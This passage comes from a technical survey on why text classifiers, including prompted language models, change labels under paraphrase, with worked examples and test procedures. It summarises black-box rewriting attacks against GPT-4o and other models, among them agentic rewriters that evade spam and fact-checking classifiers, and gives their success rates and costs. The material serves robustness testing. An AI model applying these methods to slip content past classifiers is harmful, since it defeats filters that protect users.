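All three parts should use fresh sessions within a short period. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) ran each model ten times in fresh sessions with the same prompt, at nearly the same time. It treats repeats months apart as a measure of a different kind of reliability. A long gap would also give the provider of a commercial model time to change it.

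The numbers in this example are invented. A prompted classifier labels 100 film reviews correctly on its first run, and the tester then runs it once more for each part of the test.

| What the tester changes (invented numbers) | Labels that change, out of 100 | Changes above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
| The review | 10 | 6 |
| The instruction | 7 | 3 |

Rewording the reviews seems to flip 10 predictions, but running the same reviews again flips 4. So about 4 of the 10 apparent flips are noise, and rewording itself flips about 6% of predictions.

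To find out which flips are noise, the tester runs the original and reworded versions of each of those ten reviews nine more times, which takes 180 queries.

| Number of reviews (invented) | Original labelled correctly | Rewording labelled correctly | Cause of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs | Rewording |
| 1 | 8 of 9 runs | 2 of 9 runs | Rewording |
| 3 | 6 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs | Noise |
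| 1 | 5 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs | Noise |

On the last four reviews, the classifier is unreliable with either wording. That is a weakness too, but not oversensitivity to paraphrase.

The extra runs matter because a difference of 10 to 4 could be luck. If no review changed in both runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time by chance. Rerunning only the flipped reviews misses rewordings that usually cause an error but didn't on the first try. Where possible, a tester should run every text several times and compare the most common labels.

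An attack that tries many rewordings needs a stricter baseline, because each query is another chance for noise to flip the label. If each query had a 2% chance of a flip, submitting an unchanged text ten times would produce at least one wrong label for 18% of texts. The actual figure would usually be lower, because noise is concentrated in borderline texts. The tester can measure it by submitting each original text as many times as the attack is allowed to query.

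### Recent attacks on prompted classifiers

The table covers three attacks. In two of them, a language model rewords the text. The third, TDOA, by Wang, Liang and colleagues, swaps synonyms but needs only one query per text. Success rates are listed in the same order as the victim models.

| Attack | Victim models | Task | Queries per text | Success rate | Check of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
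| TDOA | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Sentiment, five levels | 1 | 32.0%, 50.8% | Embedding similarity |
| TDOA | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Six emotions | 1 | 40.8%, 50.3% | Embedding similarity |
| Bethany and colleagues | Systems using GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Sonar | Whether a political claim is true | Up to 10 | 40.3%, 30.4%, 20.0% | Two similarity scores and GPT-4o |
| Sultana and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B | Spam text messages | Up to 8 rounds | 51.5%, 63.5% | Similarity score from a language model |

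TDOA first submits 50 texts to the victim and records its labels. It turns each text and its label into embeddings, groups these into three clusters, and trains a small substitute model to predict the cluster. To attack a text, it finds the cluster least similar to it and ranks the words by how much deleting each one moves the substitute's prediction towards that cluster. It then replaces the highest-ranked words with synonyms until the substitute's prediction changes or the text becomes too different from the original. It submits only the finished edit to the victim, which is the one query counted per text. That count excludes the initial 50 queries, whose results are reused for all later texts.

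With five candidate edits per text, TDOA succeeded on 80.7% of the sentiment texts against GPT-4.1. An earlier word-substitution attack, which prompts the model for its confidence, succeeded on 66.8% with about 16 queries. Hiding a classifier's scores therefore doesn't protect it from attack.

The 50.8% probably overstates how often a true paraphrase fools GPT-4.1. An attack counts as a success if the new label differs from the old one, so a change from "very positive" to "positive" is enough, and people might well disagree about that boundary too. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the label changes when the text stays the same. They also used only embeddings to check that the meaning was preserved, and embeddings are a weak filter.

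Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked systems that look up evidence on the web before judging a claim, a task close to entailment. GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a second copy of GPT-4o revises the first one's instructions after each failure. Without these revisions, the attack succeeded on only 35.9%, 20.1% and 14.6% of claims, so most of its success came from repeated rewriting.

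Each rewrite had to pass two similarity thresholds, a GPT-4o check that the central claim was the same, and a fluency check. Three people had helped set the thresholds by judging 200 other pairs, but nobody judged the successful rewrites, which often contained words such as "might" and "reportedly". "The mayor reportedly cut the budget" can be true when "The mayor cut the budget" is false, so a system that changes its answer may be right. Bethany and colleagues also ran the experiment only once and didn't submit unchanged claims ten times as a baseline. Search results that vary between queries could add to the noise.

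*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses several language models, or several copies of one. One explains the classifier's decision, another turns the explanation into advice, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. An older attack tested on the same spam messages succeeded at most 1% of the time. It uses a language model that follows fixed instructions to paraphrase the text or add typing errors.

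A simpler version of the new attack seemed to work even better against Llama, with 74.0% success on spam. But when the researchers read the rewrites, they found that many kept only fragments of the original message, although Llama had scored them as very similar to it. Others replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, and a message without a working link or number may no longer be spam. Sultana and colleagues therefore recommend GPT-4o for the similarity check, but people should still read a sample.

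Chance affects the rewriter's output as well as the victim's. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* drew the rewriter's temperature at random for each of 330 attack sequences per model, so the results don't depend on one setting. These attacks are cheap enough to repeat. On GPT-4o, Sultana and colleagues' attack cost about 7 cents per text, and Bethany and colleagues' cost 30 to 50 cents.

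### Rewording the instruction

Equivalent instructions can produce different labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can have large effects, especially in tasks that require interpretation. The paper measures stability by pairwise agreement, which a tester can calculate for each pair of instructions as the share of texts that get the same label from both.

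Reiter and colleagues compared this kind of variation with noise. They kept the definitions of offensive language and hate speech the same and varied the rest of the task. The model judged the two qualities together, in either order, or in separate queries. It saw one tweet or six, with or without a request for a confidence score. Median agreement was 0.76 between designs and 0.91 between runs of one design. With two equally common labels, this would mean that labels differed on 12% of texts between designs and 4.5% between runs. Noise can't explain the gap, because the comparison between designs used each design's most common label from three runs, which removes some of the noise.

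People's labels also depend on how researchers ask the question, but less than language models' labels do. The share of tweets in each category had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when people answered five versions of a questionnaire about the same tweets, compared with nearly 6 across the 12 designs for language models. These designs are not all paraphrases of one another, so the results don't show how much rewording the instruction alone would matter.

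### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies have exaggerated how sensitive models are to changes in instructions by scoring answers too rigidly. The researchers tested seven models on question-answering and mathematics tasks, with 12 versions of the instruction for each task. A common way to score multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and ignores what it would write. If a new instruction leads the model to phrase its answer differently, these probabilities may no longer reflect its choice. The researchers instead let the model write an answer and had a second language model decide whether it was correct.

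The scoring method made a large difference. On school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the second method as 17 points, which is impossible with that standard deviation and 12 instructions. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

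But average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. People checked the answers to 50 questions per task under all 12 instructions. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some instructions and wrong under others. A tester looking for inconsistent labels can't ignore these changes, though a developer comparing models by average accuracy may be able to.

Scoring errors are also unlikely to explain the results on tweets, because only one of the 756,000 responses that Reiter and colleagues collected was unusable. Testers can check their own results by reading the raw answers behind a sample of flips. If an answer changed from "positive" to "The sentiment is positive", the scoring program caused the flip.

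### Whether larger or reasoning models are steadier

The broadest comparison of model sizes, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), tests models on multiple-choice questions rather than sentiment or topic classification. It reworded the questions in six test collections and measured how far accuracy fell. GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase: one changed the words, one changed the sentence structure, and one changed both freely. The table shows the drop in accuracy under the most damaging edit of each type, averaged over the six collections.

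| Model | Fall in accuracy, worst paraphrase | Fall in accuracy, worst typing or spacing error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.0% | 9.4% |

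Larger models within a family were somewhat more robust to typing errors, but size made little difference for paraphrases. All the open models lost about 1% or less, while GPT-5 lost more than any of them. These small losses may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because a paraphrase by GPT-4o may use more standard language and so make a question easier. They are also net changes, so they can hide instability when answers that improve offset answers that get worse. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they can't separate the effect of wording from noise.

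They also calculate a brittleness score. If a model correctly answers a share p of a question's versions, the variance due to wording for that question is p(1 − p). This is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and highest if it is right half the time. The score is the average of this variance across questions, divided by the total variance of right and wrong answers.

The division makes accurate models look brittle. Suppose two models are each right half the time on 10 of 100 questions. On the remaining 90, the first model is always right, while the second is always right on 45 and always wrong on 45. The two models are equally unstable, but the first scores 53% and the second 10%. A tester comparing models should therefore use the average of p(1 − p) before the division, and subtract the same quantity measured over repeated runs of the unedited questions.

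Evidence from classification tasks is also mixed. In tests by Reiter and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was the least consistent model between runs, but every model, including GPT-5.4, was less consistent when the task design changed. TDOA succeeded more often against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o. But word swaps hardly affected GPT-5 in the sentiment tests by Otmakhova and colleagues.

Romanou and colleagues say that sensitivity to wording persists across reasoning settings. But their main results for GPT-5 use its minimal reasoning setting, so they don't show how sensitive it is when it reasons at length. It is still an open question whether longer reasoning makes labels for sentiment, topic or entailment more consistent across paraphrases. None of these studies tested the flagship models of autumn 2026 on paraphrased inputs.

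## Finding out why accuracy falls

To repair a classifier, a developer needs to know why a rewording flips its predictions. A classifier may mislabel "Excellent movie", a rewording of "Excellent film", because "movie" often appeared alongside complaints in the training reviews, because the classifier was already unsure about "Excellent film", or because the tester tried fifty rewordings and kept the one the classifier handled worst. These causes can also act together. Most tests that distinguish them need only the classifier's outputs and its training texts.

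### Wordings missing from the training data

A classifier can learn that two wordings are equivalent only if its training provides evidence of it. The training questions for the visual question-answering system all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", and Ribeiro and colleagues attribute its errors on "Which" questions to that gap. They think the errors caused by *color → colour* probably reflect an American bias in the data, but they don't report how often "colour" occurs in the training questions.

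Similar errors can occur without a known gap in the training data. BiDAF also failed on some questions when "What" became "Which", and the researchers mention no such gap. A gap also can't easily explain why predictions flip when "film" and "movie" are swapped, since any large collection of movie reviews probably contains both words many times.

The simplest test is to count how often the new wording occurs in the training texts. If it never does, a gap in the training data may be the cause, but the count doesn't prove it. For stronger evidence, the developer can create a gap by removing every question that begins with "Who", retraining the model, and checking whether it now fails on "Who" questions as it does on "Which" questions. Training a second model after removing the same number of questions at random shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from having less data.

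### Words that act as votes for a label

To classify a text, fastText averages the lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent the text's words and pairs of neighbouring words. It then computes a weighted sum of that average for each label. With two labels, only the difference between the two sums matters. Each word or pair therefore adds a fixed amount to the total wherever it occurs:

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n,

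where n is the number of words and pairs in the text and each c is the contribution of one of them. If the score is above 0, the label is positive. The confidence in "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Suppose "excellent" contributes +1.0, "sucked" −0.8, "film" +0.9 and "movie" −1.2. The pair "excellent film" adds 0.2, "movie sucked" subtracts 0.1, and the other pairs contribute nothing.

| Text (invented numbers) | Calculation | Score | Confidence in "positive" |
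|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent film | (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Excellent movie | (1.0 − 1.2 + 0) / 3 | −0.07 | 48% |
| Movie sucked | (−1.2 − 0.8 − 0.1) / 3 | −0.70 | 33% |
| Film sucked | (0.9 − 0.8 + 0) / 3 | 0.03 | 51% |

The negative weight on "movie" is larger than the positive weight on "excellent", and the positive weight on "film" is larger than the negative weight on "sucked". Training could produce these weights if reviewers in the training data used "movie" mostly in complaints and "film" mostly in praise. The weights would even improve accuracy on test reviews from the same source. In a longer review with more words of praise, the total would usually be too high for one swap to change the prediction.

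The four "film" and "movie" examples that Ribeiro and colleagues print fit this account. In them, changing "film" to "movie" always turns positive into negative, and changing "movie" to "film" does the opposite. Their rule *this → that* changes predictions in both directions. It turns "Now this is a movie I really dislike" from negative to positive, but "The camera really likes her in this movie" from positive to negative. If each word made a fixed contribution, the swap would always move the score in the same direction, so the word pairs ("this is", "this movie") must have made the difference. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few chosen examples, and the researchers don't report the model's weights.

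Other datasets contain similar associations. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" is associated with pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. *Structured but Silent* (2026) measures the effect of such cues, when they mislead, on classifiers trained to recognise which capabilities a user's request calls for. The test set contains 220 requests with misleading wording.

| What the classifier uses | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
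|---|---|---|
| Single words, ignoring their order | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Internal states of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The language model's internal states helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell by a third. These requests are deliberately misleading, so the figures don't measure how often word associations cause errors on ordinary paraphrases.

In a network such as BERT, a word's effect depends on its context, so a developer can't look up its weight. The developer can instead apply *film → movie* to both positive and negative reviews and see which way the predictions flip. If nearly all the flips go from positive to negative, "movie" probably pushes predictions toward negative. The developer can also compare the scores of neutral sentences such as "I saw the film on Tuesday" and "I saw the movie on Tuesday", and check whether the two words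 are unevenly spread across the labels in the training data.

### Rare words and unusual phrasing

A model has few examples from which to learn what a rare word implies about the label. Attacks that swap synonyms often introduce rare words, because most synonyms of a common word are less common. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this difference in frequency in attacks on a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.4% accurate on IMDB reviews. They report average logarithms of word counts, which are shown in the table as approximate typical counts in the training reviews.

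| Attack | How it chooses the new word | Occurrences, old word → new word | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any WordNet synonym | 2,000 → 30 | 87.3% |
| Prioritised | The WordNet synonym that lowers confidence most | 2,000 → 37 | 41.5% |
| Genetic search | The best result of many combinations | 670 → 40 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | A WordNet synonym, with the most damaging swaps first | 990 → 81 | 41.0% |

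The random attack introduced words at least as rare as those from the other attacks, but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only about 6 points. Choosing the most damaging synonym lowered it by another 46. Rarity by itself therefore explains little of RoBERTa's drop. It may matter more for models trained on less text. The random attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 13 points and an LSTM's by 18. Some of those losses probably come from synonyms that didn't fit, since nobody checked the edits.

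Mozes and colleagues limited attacks to substitutes as common as the original word. The attacks became much weaker, but they also had fewer words to choose from, so the experiment can't separate the effect of word frequency from the effect of having fewer choices. A tester can avoid this problem by giving the attack equally long lists of common and rare synonyms.

Unusual phrasing may have a similar effect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, known as probes, to separate true statements from false ones using the internal states of ten language models. They then altered the statements with typing errors, odd word order or translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. On simple, unaltered statements, the probes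 for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In every model family, scores fell as perplexity rose. They fell even on questions that the model had answered correctly in a normal test.

Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. Haller and colleagues found that the models' knowledge of a topic was no more robust when the training data covered that topic better. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that answers were no more consistent across paraphrases of sentences from the training data than across paraphrases of new ones. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), sentence length alone also didn't clearly separate the paraphrases that caused factual errors from those that didn't.

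To test whether rare wording causes the errors, a developer can group valid edits by the frequency of the new word, or by the perplexity of the whole text, and compare flip rates between groups. The synonyms or paraphrases should be chosen at random. If an attack has selected the damaging ones, the comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the attack's search.

Most current language models also split rare words into smaller units. "Odoriferous", for example, might become three pieces that each occur in many unrelated words, and the model has to infer the meaning from the combination. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that typing errors changed a model's internal states more than stray spaces, capitals and punctuation did, and that swapping words for synonyms changed them least. They attribute this order to splitting, because a typing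 error breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces. But a misspelled word is also unfamiliar as a whole, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from splitting.

A better test uses pairs of synonyms that are about equally common in the training data, where the model keeps one word whole and splits the other into pieces. If the split words cause more flips than the whole words in the same sentences, splitting probably contributes. Splitting can't explain the flips of the fastText classifier, which used whole words and pairs of words.

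### Predictions that were already uncertain

An edit flips a prediction if it moves the score past the boundary between two labels. In the fastText example, "Excellent film" had a confidence of only 67%, so a moderate change in the score was enough. Whether an edit flips a prediction therefore depends on both the original score and how far the word association moves it.

Yoon and colleagues' results on negated questions fit this account, since models repeated their answer more often when their confidence in it had been higher. But high confidence doesn't rule out a flip. In one example from Chen and colleagues, BERT went from 99.3% confidence in "entailment" to 94.7% confidence in "neutral". In another, from Mozes and colleagues, RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence, but switched to negative with 56.3% confidence when "smart" became "impertinent"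 and "sweet" became "odoriferous".

Both edits are poor. The first produced "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles", and calling a comedy impertinent and odoriferous is hardly praise. These examples therefore don't show that a good paraphrase often overturns a confident prediction. A developer can find out by grouping texts by the classifier's confidence before the edit:

| Confidence before the edit (invented numbers) | Correctly labelled texts | Flips | Flip rate |
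|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 70% to 90% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Above 90% | 660 | 20 | 3% |

The flip rate for texts with a confidence above 90% is about an eighth of the rate in the least confident group. These texts still account for half of the 40 flips because most of the texts are in that group. Closeness to the boundary helps explain many of the flips in the first two rows. The 20 flips in the last row are the best place to look for strong word associations or gaps.

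This test is only as reliable as the confidence scores. If a classifier gives nearly every text a score above 99%, the developer should group the texts by rank, for example by putting the tenth with the lowest scores in one group.

### Trying rewordings until one works

Some of the drop in accuracy after an attack comes from the number of attempts. Suppose each rewording of a text has a 3% chance of flipping the prediction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k rewordings does so is

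1 − (1 − 0.03)^k.

| Rewordings tried per text | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the classifier labelled every original correctly, its average accuracy over single rewordings is 97%. Its worst-case accuracy, which counts a text as wrong if any of its 20 rewordings fools the classifier, is 54%. Testers should report both figures, because the average is closer to what users experience and the worst case is closer to what a spammer can achieve with 20 attempts. They should also report the number of rewordings per text.

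In practice, the flips are not independent. If 3% of the texts flip under every rewording and the rest never do, 20 attempts succeed on 3% of texts, the same as one attempt. To see where a classifier lies between this extreme and independence, a tester can generate 20 valid rewordings of each text without using the classifier's output, and record the share pᵢ that flip text i. The average of pᵢ is the average flip rate. The share of texts with pᵢ above 0 is the worst-case flip rate for those 20 rewordings. If the worst-case rate is many times the average, the flips are spread over many texts, and a search can exploit them.

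In tests by Mozes and colleagues, choosing the most damaging synonym instead of a random one lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by another 46 points. But the loss isn't always small without a search for the most damaging edit. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that plain paraphrases of school science questions lowered the accuracy of two models with 7 billion parameters by 6 to 10 percentage points. These are net losses, since some answers also changed from wrong to right.

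### Edits that changed the correct label

Some flips come from invalid edits, and the share that do can be larger for a better classifier.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 edits, and 100 of them are invalid because they change the correct label. If a classifier flips its prediction on 90 of the invalid edits and 20% of the 900 valid ones, it makes 180 real errors, and a third of its flips are invalid. If a better classifier also flips on 90 of the invalid edits but on only 3% of the valid ones, it makes 27 real errors, and 77% of its flips are invalid. The share of valid flips depends on the classifier even when the generator is equally good, so using a validity rate measured on an older or weaker classifier can make a newer one look much more fragile than it is.

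Invalid edits can't explain every drop in accuracy, because readers usually gave TextFooler's edited texts the original label. To measure the effect of invalid edits on a particular classifier, judges should label two samples of edited texts, one where the classifier's prediction flipped and one where it didn't, without knowing which is which. If the correct label changed much more often in the first sample, the generator's overall rate of invalid edits will understate the share of flips that came from them.

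### Whether fragile clues are real patterns

The word-association account resembles a general theory that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above 0, and robust when that average stays above 0 even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robustness, so a model will use any pattern that helps it predict the label.

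This definition works for text if the allowed changes are edits that preserve meaning. Let f be +1 for a review that contains "film" and −1 for one that contains "movie". Suppose 60% of the "film" reviews are positive and 60% of the "movie" reviews are negative. The feature's usefulness is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The feature therefore helps predict sentiment in the original reviews, but an adversary who can swap the words will always choose the misleading one, which lowers that value to −1.

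Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory on photographs. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, every picture looked like the original with an incorrect label. A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary test pictures with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in normal pictures.

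They also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this and got a weaker result. Against one standard strength of attack, the network was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked pictures. They found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions the theory, by examining whether fragile features are useful enough for a network to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

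Accuracy can fall because of a quirk in one trained model, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. To separate bugs from fragile features, which are patterns in the data, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. An alteration that also changes the copies' output probably exploits a fragile feature, while one that affects only the original model probably exploits a bug. Bugs accounted for a sizeable share of the successful alterations when the attack could change the pictures only very slightly. Stronger attacks relied mainly on fragile features.

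The evidence for text is mixed. Yuan and colleagues' synonym rules fooled classifiers they had never queried, and Kassem and Saad report that a paraphraser trained against one classifier also works against others trained on the same data. Both results suggest that classifiers share patterns. But most candidates for Adversarial GLUE were rejected because they didn't also fool the other test models, so many flips seem to be specific to one model.

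A developer can run the same test by retraining the classifier four times with different random seeds and submitting the flipped texts to each copy. If all the copies make the same error, the cause is probably in the training data. This test has two weaknesses with text. An invalid edit will also change the label in every copy, so people must check the edits first. Copies of a fine-tuned model usually start from the same pretrained network, so they may share faults that don't come from the developer's own data.

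A developer can inspect fragile features more easily in text than in images. People can't see these features in a photograph, but they can read the word "movie" and count how often it occurs with each label.

### When a classifier ignores too much

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument for why training against oversensitivity creates overstability, the trade-off that Chen and colleagues found.

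The argument depends on how the training measures the size of a change. Suppose a picture x has two altered versions. x₁ has the same correct label as x but is at distance 5 from it, while x₂ has a different correct label but is only at distance 3. A model that ignores every change up to distance 2 can still be wrong about x₁, and one that ignores every change up to 5 must be wrong about x₂, so no limit prevents both errors. A distance that always put texts or pictures with the same label closer together than those with different labels would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

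They demonstrated the problem with pictures of handwritten digits. A mathematical guarantee showed that no change within a set limit could alter one model's correct predictions on 87% of the test pictures. They then changed pictures within that limit so that people saw a different digit. The model's labels matched people's on 60% of the pictures altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand.

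The mismatch between distance and meaning is at least as bad in text, where adding "not" is a smaller edit than most paraphrases. The trade-off that Chen and colleagues found was stronger when each training step used fewer examples. They take this as a sign that the models overfit to the synonyms.

The argument applies when a numerical distance replaces human judgement. If people have confirmed that "film" and "movie" are interchangeable in movie reviews, a model can learn to treat them alike without learning to ignore "not". Tramèr and colleagues suggest that adding suitably altered training examples might reduce both faults.

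Their theory also explains why a robust clue can mislead a classifier. Suppose nearly every training review that names a certain director is positive. Synonym swaps leave the name unchanged, so a classifier that relies on it will seem very stable under those edits. But it may also label "This director has made a terrible film" positive. Testers can check for this fault by making edits that change the correct label and counting how often the prediction stays the same.

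### Where two wordings part inside a model

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare what happens inside language models when they process equivalent texts. A model works in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, its internal state, to the next. Liu and Chu derive an approximate limit on how much a rewording can change the log probability of the correct answer:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖,

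where ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the internal states for the two wordings, and ‖g‖ measures how strongly small changes in the state affect the answer. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, while an image classifier draws pictures of the same class together.

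This comparison is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the image states to a length of 1, which capped those distances at 2, but they can't have done the same for the language model. Some of the growth may only reflect larger numbers in the later layers' lists. A high limit also allows a large change but doesn't cause one. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at one layer, the model became less sensitive. This confirms that the difference between the states matters, but the same would happen in almost any network, because the later layers would receive more similar information.

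In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the layer where a model begins to treat the original and edited versions of a problem differently. They changed names, or number formats such as "$5" to "5 dollars", in 677 school mathematics problems. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 29% to 45% of the problems. At each layer, they read off the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the answer flipped, the words for the two versions began to differ about two layers earlier, on average, than when it did not. This signal is weak, since the best measure they tried scored only 0.68 at separating flips from stable answers, where 0.5 is chance.

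They also copied internal states from the original problem into the altered one. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flipped cases for Llama 3, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. The fault seems to be in identifiable places in Llama 3 and spread out in the other two, so a diagnosis for one model may not apply to another.

Studies that train probes on internal states also disagree about how closely those states depend on wording:

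- In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe that separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. This may be a fault of the probe, which had learned from one set of wordings. Haller and colleagues avoided the problem by training new probes on the altered texts.
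- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing how formally a medical question was phrased left the separation of true and false answers largely intact. Negation and a switch to a different collection of questions did not.
- *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) asked about truth with the labels "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No". The choice of labels hardly affected the probes for Llama 3.1 at any layer. For Gemma 2 it had a large effect in the early layers and a smaller one later on.

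None of these experiments used sentiment or topic classification. For most developers, the tests that compare outputs and training data also require fewer resources and are easier to interpret.

### An order for the tests

The checks that decide which flips are real errors should come first, because every later test depends on them. Tests that need only the classifier's outputs come next, then those that need the training data, and finally those that require retraining. A developer can stop once a cause explains most of the real errors and the rest are too few to matter.

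| Step | Test | Result that points to a cause | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a prompted classifier, run the unedited texts again | Labels change about as often as after the edits | Noise |
| 2 | Have people label flipped and unflipped edits | The correct label changed in many flipped texts | Invalid edits |
| 3 | Compare single random rewordings with the worst of 20 | Few flips on average, but many in the worst case | Search |
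| 4 | Group flip rates by confidence before the edit | Much higher rates at low confidence | Closeness to the boundary |
| 5 | Check the direction of the flips and the scores of neutral sentences | Flips nearly all go towards one label | Word–label association |
| 6 | Count the old and new wordings in the training data, by label | The new wording is absent, rare or mostly in one label | Gap, rarity or word–label association |
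| 7 | Compare equally common synonyms that the model splits or keeps whole | More flips for split words | Subword splitting |
| 8 | Retrain with other random seeds | Other copies don't make the error | Quirk of one trained model |
| 9 | Retrain without a familiar wording | The same kind of error appears for that wording | Gap in the training data |

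## Repairing the classifier and testing the repair

Once a developer knows which edits cause errors, the obvious repair is data augmentation, which means adding edited copies of the training texts with their original labels and retraining the classifier. This usually fixes the errors caused by the kinds of edits that were added. It is much less certain to help with other edits, and a weak test can easily miss the difference.

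### Retraining on rules

Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, 4 for visual questions and 16 for sentiment, and applied them to the training data. They retrained each model on the original data plus the edited copies. They then applied the same rules to validation texts that the model had labelled correctly. The error rate on these edited texts fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for visual questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment. On unedited texts, it rose from 44.4% to 45.7% for visual questions and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% for sentiment. Changes this small can result from retraining with a different random seed.

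An invented example shows why this works. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "film", 60 of them positive, and another 100 contain "movie", 40 of them positive. The developer applies *film → movie* and *movie → film* and keeps the originals. "Movie" now occurs in 100 positive reviews (40 original, 60 edited) and 100 negative ones (60 original, 40 edited). The totals for "film" are the same. Neither word predicts the label any longer, so giving them opposite weights no longer helps the classifier fit the training data. For visual questions, the rule *What NOUN → Which NOUN* also adds a kind of question that was missing from the training data.

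But the test used the same rules as the training, so it shows that the models learned to handle 4 or 16 particular edits, not that they became less sensitive to rewording in general. In the example above, the classifier could still have a bad weight for "flick". A repair can be this narrow. Naik and colleagues retrained a model that learned to ignore only one particular clause.

### Retraining on paraphrases

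Iyyer and colleagues did the same with whole-sentence paraphrases. They paraphrased the training texts with SCPN, their generator that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen structure, and retrained their LSTM classifiers on the originals and paraphrases together. They ran a separate experiment with back-translation, and each time they tested the retrained classifier on held-out paraphrases from the same generator.

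| Paraphrases added | Task | Examples broken, before → after | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | Sentiment | 41.8% → 31.4% | 83.1% → 83.0% |
| SCPN | Entailment | 33.8% → 19.8% | 82.1% → 82.7% |
| Back-translation | Sentiment | 20.2% → 20.0% | 83.1% → 82.3% |
| Back-translation | Entailment | 20.4% → 11.2% | 82.1% → 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the number of broken examples by a quarter on sentiment and by two fifths on entailment. These reductions are smaller than those from the rules, probably because a rule such as replacing "film" with "movie" makes the same change every time, while a sentence structure can affect each sentence differently. Iyyer and colleagues caution that they used the same templates for training and testing, so the classifiers may be no better on other structures.

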